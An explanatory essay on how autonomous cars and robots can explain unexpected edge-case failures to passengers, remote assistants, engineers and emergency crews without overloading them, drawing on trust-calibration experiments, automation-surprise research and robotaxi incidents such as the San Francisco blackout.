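# Explaining the unexpected failures of autonomous systems without overloading the people who use them

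## What an edge-case failure is and what an explanation can do about it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human commands. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and the rovers that inspect nuclear waste stores. These systems handle most situations, but occasionally one does something that nobody present can explain. Research on explaining such failures draws on machine learning and on much older studies of pilots and cockpit automation. The practical problem is deciding what to tell the people involved, and when, so that they understand enough to act well without being overloaded.

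Suppose a driverless car stops in its lane on a clear, dry road. The passenger sees nothing ahead and wants to know whether to stay put. A remote assistant, who answers the car software's requests for help from an operations centre, opens the video feed and has to work out whether the car can safely go on. The next morning an engineer searches the logs for the piece of software that caused the stop and wonders whether the rest of the fleet will do the same on that road. All three want to know why the car stopped, but one answer would hardly serve them all. Motor1 reported a real case in *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*, in which a woman sat behind two motionless Waymo robotaxis for 50 minutes before she called the police.

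### What counts as an edge case

An edge case is a rare situation that a system's design, training data or tests covered poorly or not at all. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines the term more narrowly as a single parameter with a rare but plausible value, such as a very low sun, and uses "corner case" for a combination of such values. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer, uses a broader definition in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which includes anything under-represented in the training data, however common it may be in the world. For example, ice-cream vans are common, but they may be an edge case for a car trained on data collected in winter.

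Tech Brew (2026) reported that many robotaxi mishaps, including trouble around school buses, are not called edge cases because the situations are relatively common. On Koopman's reading these mishaps still qualify, because the term depends on the system's exposure to a situation rather than the public's. Koopman's emphasis is more useful to anyone who has to explain a failure, since a failure in front of a school bus baffles a passenger precisely because no human driver would have found the bus puzzling.

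Koopman goes further and argues that any mistake by a self-driving car that isn't caused by an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. That definition is too broad to be useful for explaining failures, because it groups together mistakes that need different explanations.

The situation may be absent from the training data. For example, there may be an unfamiliar kind of temporary sign beside the stopped car. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction sites. A combination of familiar things can also be new. A pedestrian may rest a hand on a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker may hold a stop sign on a loose pole. Both scenes contain a person and a stop sign, but in the second the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign.

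An edge-case failure can also happen in a familiar situation that the software misperceives. The car may have stopped because its perception software classified a fresh patch of tar as a solid object. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole. Such a system's training data includes plenty of people, but the surroundings caused the detector to miss this one.

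The third source is a gap between components. For example, the perception software may report an open lane while the planner, which chooses the car's path, uses a map that still lists yesterday's roadworks. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in a test car from the company Motional, whose planner received no data about cyclists although the perception software detected them.

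These stops look the same to a passenger, but a remote assistant has to handle each one differently. The assistant can clear the car to drive over the tar and has to read the unfamiliar sign for it, but can't fix the map for the next car, which will stop in the same place.

### Why testing leaves rare cases behind

A company might hope to drive until its cars have met everything. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event and each turns up once in ten million miles. Most people would never meet any given kind in a lifetime of driving. But the rates add up:

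1,000 kinds × 1 event per 10,000,000 miles = 1 event per 10,000 miles

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that the fleet drove over four million miles and gave 400,000 rides a week. At the imagined rate, that would mean about 400 unusual events a week, or one in every thousand rides. The real rate is not public. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the result of an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that began in February 2026, all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

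In this toy world patience would eventually pay. If the events arrive independently, ten million miles of testing would still miss about 37% of the kinds, because chance brings some of them twice and others not at all, and thirty million miles would miss about 5%. Whether patience pays on real roads depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each one is. Koopman's NASA talk compared two cases, each with one unsafe surprise per million miles overall:

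| | Few kinds of surprise | Very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | once in 100 million miles | once in 100 billion miles |
| Seen in a billion test miles | all, about ten times each | about 1% of them |
| Miles per surprise once engineers fix what they saw | with luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million, up from 1 million |

The right-hand column describes what statisticians call a heavy tail, a huge number of events that are each negligible but significant in total. Driving a billion miles and perfectly repairing every fault exposed would improve the car by 1%. Nobody knows exactly how heavy the real tail is, and Koopman's 2018 slide had a question mark after the phrase "heavy tail". In the later essay, Koopman judges that the industry will probably not solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

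The calculation also assumes that repairs work, but they may not. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. A growing fleet also encounters more rare situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described cars in 15 US cities that kept encountering situations they had not been prepared to handle. In November 2026, as Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, neither of which would seem exotic to a human driver.

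### What an explanation can change

Companies rely on people to handle the cases the system can't, and the explanation is for those people. It can change what they believe about the car, what they notice and what they do next, but it can't eliminate the edge case. Researchers have a name for each of these effects.

Explainable AI means methods that let a system explain why it acted, what its limits are and roughly what it will do next, which is close to Kenny and colleagues' working definition. For the stopped car, a screen might show that the software has detected an object in the lane, that such detections are unreliable on dark road surfaces, and that the car will wait for a remote assistant to check.

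A mental model is a person's working idea of how the system behaves and why. If the car makes a long stop because of a patch of tar, passengers' mental models can mislead them about the cause. A passenger who believes the car only stops for a good reason will search the road for a hidden hazard, and one who assumes any long stop is a breakdown may open the door into traffic.

Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Mica Endsley's definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes, has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen shortly. The remote assistant first perceives a stationary car, a dark patch ahead and a cyclist coming up behind. The assistant then comprehends that the patch is tar and that the software has mistaken it for an object. Finally, the assistant projects that the car, if cleared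 to go, will pull away just as the cyclist draws level. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley treats attention and working memory as the main limits on situation awareness, and mental models as one way people get around them. For example, an assistant who already knows that fresh tar causes false stops may need only a glance to understand the scene.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. An assistant who overtrusts the car assumes there must be an object ahead and leaves the car blocking the lane. An assistant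 who has come to distrust it after three false stops that morning may clear it to go when the object is real. Lee and See add that trust can attach to a single function, so after the failure the passenger has reason to doubt the car's reading of dark road surfaces but no new reason to doubt its brakes.

A remote assistant's mistakes can affect what the car does, even though Waymo describes the assistant's answer as advice that the car's software can reject. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points to a federal investigation of a case in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

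Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, physiological signs or performance on a second task. An assistant who is checking camera views of the stopped car while a worried passenger talks over the intercom has little capacity left to read a paragraph about object classification. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) derive the content of explanations from the levels of situation awareness and take workload into account in deciding how much a system should explain and how often.

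### Automation surprise

The problem is older than driverless cars. By the 1990s, airliners had flight computers that could change mode and fly long stretches of a route by themselves. Sometimes they did something the crew had not expected, or failed to do something the crew was counting on. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) describes these episodes, which are still known by that name.

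*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report for NASA, describes how an automation surprise unfolds. A pilot makes a wrong entry, or the system changes mode on its own in response to its sensors. What the crew expects the aircraft to do next no longer matches its settings. The crew generally does not notice this from the displays, but only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may not have enough time to recover.

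Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the person's mental model has gaps, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The stopped car meets all three conditions, and in some respects its passenger is worse off than a pilot. Airlines taught their crews the basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job, while a passenger gets no training. An engineer could also look up the rules that a flight computer followed, whereas Koopman, in a NASA talk, called machine learning "generally inscrutable".

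Woods and Sarter also recorded that designers often responded to such episodes by saying the system had "performed as designed". In the case of the out-of-date map, every component of the stopped car could also have performed as designed, so an explanation that covers one component at a time may miss the cause.

Woods and Sarter's list of pilots' complaints, which extends an earlier one by the researcher Earl Wiener, includes "Why did it do this?" The next line is "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." Both complaints are fair, and together they show the main difficulty in explaining failures. Woods and Sarter account for this difficulty with what they call the escalation principle. The more trouble there is in the process under supervision, and the faster events move, the more monitoring, information and communication people need to cope. The machine's interface therefore tends to require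 effort from people when they have the least to spare.

Nobody needs an explanation on an ordinary trip. When a car stops in a live lane, the remote assistant badly needs one, but must also find out where the car is and what is coming up behind it. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so they begin with no knowledge of the situation. Koopman thinks they may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene.

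One way to avoid overloading people is to give them different information during and after an incident. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, from explainability, a backward-looking account of its reasons. The committee thinks people under time pressure will mostly decide from the display, while explanations improve the mental model they bring to the next incident. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, instead suggest giving less detail when someone asks for a reason in an emergency, so that the answer does not use up time needed to avert the danger.

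How sharp the conflict is depends on the design, not just on the amount of information. Several experiments that the National Academies reviewed found no rise in perceived workload when displays revealed more about the system, but another found a rise when the display added information about uncertainty.

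## Set the goal: why unexpected failures cost trust, and how much trust to aim for

When a car has baffled its passengers, the explanation should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the car is, even though its maker will want to win back the trust it lost. Trust often returns by itself once the system works again, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault, and people who supervise a faulty system need to stay wary of it.

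### How trust rises and falls

Trust in a machine tends to build gradually and drop suddenly. In *The more you know*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019) put 31 people in a driving simulator with a car that could overtake by itself on a motorway, and had them rate their trust out of seven after each manoeuvre. Among those whose car later malfunctioned, average trust rose from 5.04 to 5.69 over the first three overtakings. It fell to 5.06 after the car signalled a fault and pulled over, then recovered to 5.74 by the next rating.

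Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested a more frightening failure, in which a simulated car swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds, twice in one drive. The 40 drivers' trust fell by about a third on average, and the timing of the swerves, early or late, made no significant difference. In the early group, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve and eventually recovered in full, though more slowly than it had fallen. The drivers, who wore eye-tracking glasses, watched the road more after the failure and then gradually returned to their YouTube videos. Without information about the system's limits, they had little basis for judging whether the car would swerve again.

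Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people who supervised a process with the help of an automated aid for diagnosing faults. The aid's failures lowered trust more than its correct recommendations raised it. A likely reason is that people expected the aid to work nearly flawlessly, so its correct recommendations gave them no reason to change their minds. Psychologists call this expectation the perfect automation schema.

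The first failure may also cause most of the loss of trust. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of seven after the first failure and was still about that level after the third.

### What people bet after a robot failed

Most of these results rest on ratings, which cost participants nothing. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked people to risk money instead. Their online experiment had 326 participants and was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their hypotheses and main statistical tests in advance.

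The robot's task was to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants staked $2 of a $10 payment on either the robot or a fair coin, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each participant first watched one of eleven videos. Five showed a failure, five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success, and one showed only a success. Everyone then watched two more successes.

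The researchers counted a bet on the robot as plus the confidence rating and a bet on the coin as minus. Someone who backed the robot with confidence 4 before the first video and the coin with confidence 3 after it therefore dropped seven points, from +4 to −3. The average changes were:

| What the robot did | Change after the failure alone | Change if a success followed in the same video |
|---|---|---|
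| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded first time | n/a | +1.31 |

The order of the five failures is tentative, because the differences between them fell just short of the researchers' threshold for strong evidence after they corrected for running several tests. The thermos mistake is also unusual, because 42% of the people who watched it thought the robot had succeeded.

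Still, participants seem to have lost more trust over clumsiness than over bad judgement. The robot that binned the stapler had at least shown that it could grip and move things, and one viewer wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." This leniency could be dangerous on a road. A car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus looks more competent than one that stops abruptly for a patch of tar, so passengers may keep trusting it even though its failure should reduce their trust more.

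Later successes restored most of the lost trust. After the last two videos, 95% of all participants backed the robot with a confidence of at least 3, although it had neither apologised nor explained itself. People whose first video had shown only a failure still ended slightly lower, averaging 3.88 against 4.58 for everyone else. The stakes were low and nobody was in the room with the robot, so recovery after a frightening failure may well be slower.

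The bettors had a sensible reason to bet on the robot again. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a success rate from very few trials, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After a single failure, the robot's estimated success rate is 1/3, so the coin is the better bet. If two successes follow, the estimate rises to 3/5 and the robot becomes the better bet.

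But this robot was repeating the task it had failed. A passenger whose car stopped for fresh tar on Monday will probably meet none on Tuesday or Wednesday, so two smooth trips are almost no evidence about the fault. The passenger's trust may recover anyway. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises a similar worry that, after a driving failure, a successful conversation with the car could restore acceptance before the driving improves.

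### Why an unforeseen failure costs more

A passenger who believed that the car only stops for good reasons now knows that this is false, but has no better explanation for its behavior. If the car can be wrong about tar, it might also be wrong about a puddle, a shadow or a child. Without an accurate mental model of when the car is reliable, the passenger starts to doubt everything it does. A passenger who knew beforehand that dark road surfaces can confuse the software can attribute the failure to that specific limitation.

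Ebinger and colleagues explain the sudden fall in their drivers' trust this way, but they didn't measure mental models. Experiments that warned some people and not others are better evidence.

In a classic 2003 study, *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues showed students slides of terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

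A second simulator experiment by Kraus and colleagues supports this for cars. They told some drivers beforehand that glare and large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car pull over, and had them experience one such stop during practice. When the malfunction happened in the main drive, these drivers' average trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67. Among drivers who knew only that the car had a safe mode, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering. The warning didn't significantly lower initial trust either, though people often worry that admitting faults will.

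These two groups had only 12 and 11 people, and the researchers tested for a dip in trust within each group rather than comparing the dips directly. The warned drivers had both learned the reason for a malfunction and practised one, so either could have protected their trust. The reason may have been what mattered, because drivers in the first experiment had practised a malfunction without learning the reason for it, and their trust still dropped.

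Hiding a system's limits seems to raise trust only briefly. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, examined adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the vehicle in front. An idealised description that left out potential problems raised trust at first, but trust then fell steadily as people experienced unexpected limitations. The more mental effort people needed to correct their understanding of the system, the less they trusted it.

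If trust depends on predictability, one repeated failure should reduce it less than a series of different ones. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested this with a robot that either repeated one failure or committed three different ones. They found no significant difference in trust, though people who had seen varied failures thought the robot less intelligent after the second failure. Only 18 people saw the repeated failure, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Repetition also doesn't reveal why a failure happens, so a person can watch a robot drop a piece three times without learning when it will drop the next one.

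### Failures that look easy

Another problem with stopping for a patch of tar is that any human driver could have got it right. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) ran the classic experiments on such errors, using an automated aid for spotting targets. People whose aid erred on targets they could easily spot themselves trusted it less on difficult targets too, and performed worse overall, than people whose aid erred only on difficult targets.

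*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* explains the effect by what people blame for a failure. They can blame the task if it's hard, but if it's easy they blame the machine and infer that it probably can't manage the rest either. That inference is reasonable about people but unreliable about software, for which tar may be harder to handle than dense traffic.

Newer evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. The errors fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents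 when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not significant. A questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be did show an effect. The paper also cites two other recent studies in which errors on easy tasks made people think a system was less accurate.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange failures if they can see where the failures occur. In their experiment the pattern was fairly easy to see, because the diagrams were in order of difficulty and the errors were grouped at one end. They proposed this explanation only after the result surprised them, so it still needs to be tested separately. If it's right, robotaxi passengers who knew that school buses were a weak point would lose less trust over the school-bus failures that now baffle them.

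### The danger of too much trust

High trust can cause problems too. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), 48 drivers supervised a simulated automated car for half an hour while videos played on a tablet. They had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared. The half who had scored higher on a trust questionnaire spent more time looking at the videos, missed more pedestrians and braked more slowly. They also reported a lower workload, so a low workload score isn't always a good sign.

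The paper concludes that high-trust drivers paid less attention to the road ahead, but its figures only partly support this. Those drivers spent about 27% less time looking ahead in the first ten minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the difference over the whole half hour was not significant. The researchers also grouped drivers by the trust they already had, so the high-trust drivers may have been more inclined to watch videos for reasons other than trust.

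Overtrust leads to what human factors researchers call misuse of a system, and distrust leads to disuse. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues warn in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that people can expect too much of a system and then abandon it when it disappoints them. Explanations can push people towards misuse. The 12 airline pilots in that study trusted a flight planner more, and checked its advice less, when it showed more of its reasoning.

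### How much trust to aim for

One could object that people are right to trust a system less after it fails, because the failure is evidence about its reliability. If a new user has seen the car handle 20 awkward situations and then sees it fail at the next, Laplace's rule says their estimate of its reliability should fall from 21/22 to 21/23, or from about 95% to 91%. An engineer with a record of 100,000 situations should hardly change their estimate. The new user is right to lose more trust than the engineer because they have less evidence to go on.

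Lower trust can also make people safer. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), users of Full Self-Driving, which drivers must supervise, described unexpected manoeuvres as "wake-up calls". One user became more alert after such a manoeuvre, and another supervised the car more closely after it drove too near other traffic. An explanation that reassured these drivers would have harmed them.

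The objection is therefore a good argument against trying to restore trust, but not against calibrating it, because calibration allows trust to fall as far as the evidence warrants. The objection doesn't settle which of the car's abilities the person should now doubt, and an explanation can help with that.

Suppose the car makes 100,000 decisions about whether its lane is clear and gets 99.9% of them right. On fresh tar, which an operator can recognise on camera, it is right only 60% of the time:

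| | Fresh tar | Everywhere else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Reliability | 60% | 99.94% | 99.9% |

Tar accounts for one decision in a thousand and 40% of the errors. Now imagine an operator who can let each decision stand or spend ten seconds checking it, and suppose that a check always catches an error while an uncaught error blocks the lane for ten minutes. The expected delay from leaving a decision unchecked is:

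On tar: 0.40 × 600 seconds = 240 seconds

Elsewhere: 0.0006 × 600 seconds = 0.36 seconds

A ten-second check saves time overall on tar but wastes it elsewhere. Over 100,000 decisions, an operator who knows only the 99.9% figure and never checks loses about 17 hours to blocked lanes. An operator who saw a failure on tar, lost faith in the car and now checks everything spends about 278 hours checking. An operator who checks only on tar loses about 10 hours in all.

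A driver supervising the same car would take over before reaching the tar and otherwise leave the automation on, while still watching the road. Knowing about the tar helps the driver decide where to be most careful, but the right amount of checking depends on the stakes as well as on reliability. With these figures, checking is worthwhile everywhere once an uncaught error is worse than a delay of about four and a half hours, and an error that could kill someone is far worse than that.

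How widely the operator should doubt the car after a failure depends on the cause. If the software misreads dark surfaces in general, the operator should also check wet patches and deep shadows. If nobody yet knows why the car stopped, the operator can't tell which situations are safe and should trust the car less in all of them until somebody finds out.

Calibration can also go out of date. One of the Full Self-Driving users described having to relearn what the system could and couldn't do after every software update. An operator who has learned to check the car on fresh tar needs to hear when an update fixes the problem or brings it back.

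## Find out who needs to know what

News of a software update matters to an operator who checks an autonomous car's decisions, but not to a passenger, who never checks them. The value of information depends on what the recipient has to decide, so a designer should work out that decision before writing any explanation.

### Work back from the decision

The designer lists the actions open to the person and asks which facts would make them switch actions. Any fact that would leave the choice unchanged can wait. The person has to be able to take in the remaining facts in the time they have.

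Suppose a car stops at an intersection where a power cut has turned off the traffic lights. It has sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may cross, and an ambulance is coming up behind. The table covers five people who might have to deal with this car, including a safety driver (a trained employee who sits at the wheel during testing).

| Person | Decision | Time available | Least information that suffices |
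|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Brake, or leave it to the car | About 1.5 seconds on the approach | Whether the car plans to stop |
| Passenger | Stay in, get out or call for help | Tens of seconds to minutes | The car is waiting for an answer, whether it is safe to get out, and when to expect news |
| Remote assistant | Let the car cross, or hold it | Seconds | What the car needs confirmed, and a live view of the crossing traffic and the ambulance |
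| Police officer or firefighter | Wait, go round or move the car | Seconds to a few minutes | Whether the car will soon move by itself, how to take control if not, and whether anyone is inside |
| Engineer | Pause the fleet, repair the software or do neither | Minutes for a pause, days for a repair | What triggered the stop, where else it will happen and how many cars it affects |

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres a second and needs about 30 metres to stop under firm braking of 3 metres per second squared. If the safety driver notices the dark lights from 50 metres away, that leaves 20 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to decide what to do. That is enough time to see a "stopping" symbol but not to read why the car is stopping.

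A passenger has more time for an explanation, but somebody has to be able to reach them. According to company letters that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published, Tesla's remote staff can talk with riders over two-way audio, while Motional's remote assistants have no access to cabin cameras or sound. In a setup like Motional's, the explanation has to come from the car itself or from another team.

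Remote assistants also differ in what they can do. Waymo's can suggest a path, which the car may reject. Tesla's can reboot the system, nudge the car backwards or forwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. An assistant who can reboot the system needs to know whether the software has crashed, but that information is of little use to one who can only answer yes-or-no questions. Waymo said the average time from request to advice was "a matter of seconds", including the time to send the data.

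The cause of a stop hardly matters to a police officer who has to move the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described a Waymo that stopped sideways during a U-turn in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. An officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists and got in after about 30 seconds. The officer then took nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, during which the ambulance looked for another route. Clearer instructions for taking control might have saved the officer time, but explaining why the U-turn had failed wouldn't have.

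Missing information about a rider can also change the emergency response. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reported 99 calls about unresponsive riders in Waymo's first nine months in Austin. When remote staff can't tell dispatchers enough about the rider's condition, the dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack.

This method undervalues facts that only help later. A passenger who learns that the car asks for help when traffic lights are out will be calmer the next time it happens, even if knowing this changes nothing tonight. The passenger's fear also matters, whether or not it affects a decision. Both are good reasons to give a fuller explanation once the car is moving again and nothing urgent needs the passenger's attention.

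### Two frameworks for sorting the content

Two frameworks based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness help designers check that they haven't missed a kind of information. One is Sanneman and Shah's SAFE-AI. The other is the agent transparency model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014 for people who work alongside robots.

| Level | SAFE-AI explains | Chen and colleagues' model displays |
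|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system did or is doing | The agent's current state, goals and plan |
| 2 | Why it did so, in terms of its goals | Its reasoning and the constraints it weighed |
| 3 | What it will do next, or what would have led to a different outcome | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is |

At the dark intersection, a level 1 message in SAFE-AI would be that the car has stopped and asked for confirmation. Level 2 adds that the lights are out, and level 3 adds that the car will cross once it gets an answer.

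The frameworks differ most at level 3. Chen and colleagues explicitly include uncertainty at that level, because a supervisor who sees a prediction without its uncertainty may rely on it too much. Sanneman and Shah include counterfactuals, such as that the car would have crossed unaided if the lights had been working. The counterfactual is more useful to an engineer, while the uncertainty is more useful to an assistant who has to decide whether to let the car go.

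Chen and colleagues' model describes what a display should show about a robotic teammate, and a later version adds the information that the robot needs about the human. Sanneman and Shah's framework covers AI systems more generally. It derives the content from each user's needs and includes a way to test whether those needs were met. It therefore suits the early question of who needs what, while Chen and colleagues' model is more useful for laying out a supervisor's screen.

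People don't all need to work through every level in order. The safety driver needs one item from level 3 and has no time for level 2. An engineer will spend most of the week on level 2.

### Ask the people who will use it

The table above is guesswork until somebody checks it with passengers and firefighters. One established technique for this is Endsley's goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced staff about their goals, breaks each goal into the decisions it involves, and asks what they need to perceive, understand and predict for each decision. This produces a list of information needs that doesn't depend on what the software records.

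Finding out who needs to know what is harder for a new system, because nobody has experience of its failures. Luckcuck and colleagues describe how a group working on robots for the nuclear industry presented 16 stakeholders with invented scenarios, asked what information each person would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things to one another. They also cite a related approach that puts ethical questions into short stories, because people asked directly tend to give the answer that makes them look good.

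Luckcuck and colleagues use the example of a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste to show how two people can need different explanations of the same machine. The rover's operator might ask why it went to waypoint C rather than B. A useful answer would be that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B, with a picture so that the operator can check. A nuclear inspector wants to know whether the rover would ever break a safety rule, so might ask why it can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a waste drum.

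Sixteen people can reveal needs that a designer overlooked, but they can't show how common those needs are. People answering calmly in an interview may also ask for more information than they could use in an emergency. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found this problem with drones in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). Drawing on earlier work with stakeholders, they had built a screen on which each drone reported what it had detected, how it was responding and why. They then showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students who knew drone operations. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all.

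Each of those explanations was sensible, but too many arrived at once, a problem that interviews about one drone at a time would never have revealed. Firefighters in the earlier work had hinted at this when they said that, once a drone found a victim, they wanted to concentrate entirely on the victim. Designers should therefore ask people what they would need to know, and what they would ignore, when many problems occur at once as well as in a typical failure.

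Observation can fill some of the gaps. *Explainability in Automated Driving* used video and field notes from real drives, along with interviews afterwards, to identify the conditions in which people look for an explanation. A person's state and preferences also matter, but they affect how a system delivers an explanation more than which decision the explanation supports.

### When a whole support team is overloaded

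On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

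A Waymo product director told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had handled the early stages of the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. As the blackout continued into the evening, more cars sent requests for help, responses took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records that the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

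A simplified calculation shows how such a queue builds up. Imagine 800 cars that each reach a dark signal after two minutes of driving and always ask for confirmation. Forty assistants each take 10 seconds to answer, so the team can handle 240 requests a minute. Without any waiting, the cars would send about 370. The queue grows until so many cars are stuck in it that the rest send only as many requests as the team can answer:

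Time between one car's answers: 800 ÷ 240 = 3 minutes 20 seconds

Wait for each answer: 3 minutes 20 seconds − 2 minutes of driving = 80 seconds

Cars waiting at any moment: 800 − (240 × 2) = 320

Suppose the request takes five seconds longer to read. The team can then answer only 160 requests a minute, the wait rises to three minutes, and 480 cars are standing still. An assistant with one car would barely notice those five seconds. If the cars instead asked at only every second signal, they would send about 190 requests a minute and the queue would almost disappear.

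All of these figures except the fleet size are invented, and the real system is more complicated. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide as of February 2026, they also served other cities, and the cars normally resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. But the calculation shows that a team can be overloaded even when every question is easy and no single assistant finds the work confusing. A workload questionnaire about one request would not detect this overload.

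The overload also affected people who had never used the service. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, including an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes and firefighters on their way to the substation fire.

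Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the stops themselves, since the cars were supposed to request confirmation. But the company's rule for when to request it was part of the design, and it didn't allow for hundreds of cars requesting it for the same reason at once.

Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, which in effect answers the question once for the whole fleet. The assistants' screens could do the same, showing one message that a power cut has stopped 300 cars instead of 300 messages about dark lights. An assistant would then also see which cars to move first. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be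 difficult to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). It called this "unacceptable" and asked developers to come to a meeting by the end of the month with solutions.

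In the letter, the regulator also insisted that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". They could still be edge cases under Koopman's broader definition if a car's training covered them poorly, but the regulator fairly objects to using the term as an excuse. A company can explain accurately that its training data contained few flares, but fire crews have no use for that explanation and would reasonably expect the company to have collected more such data.

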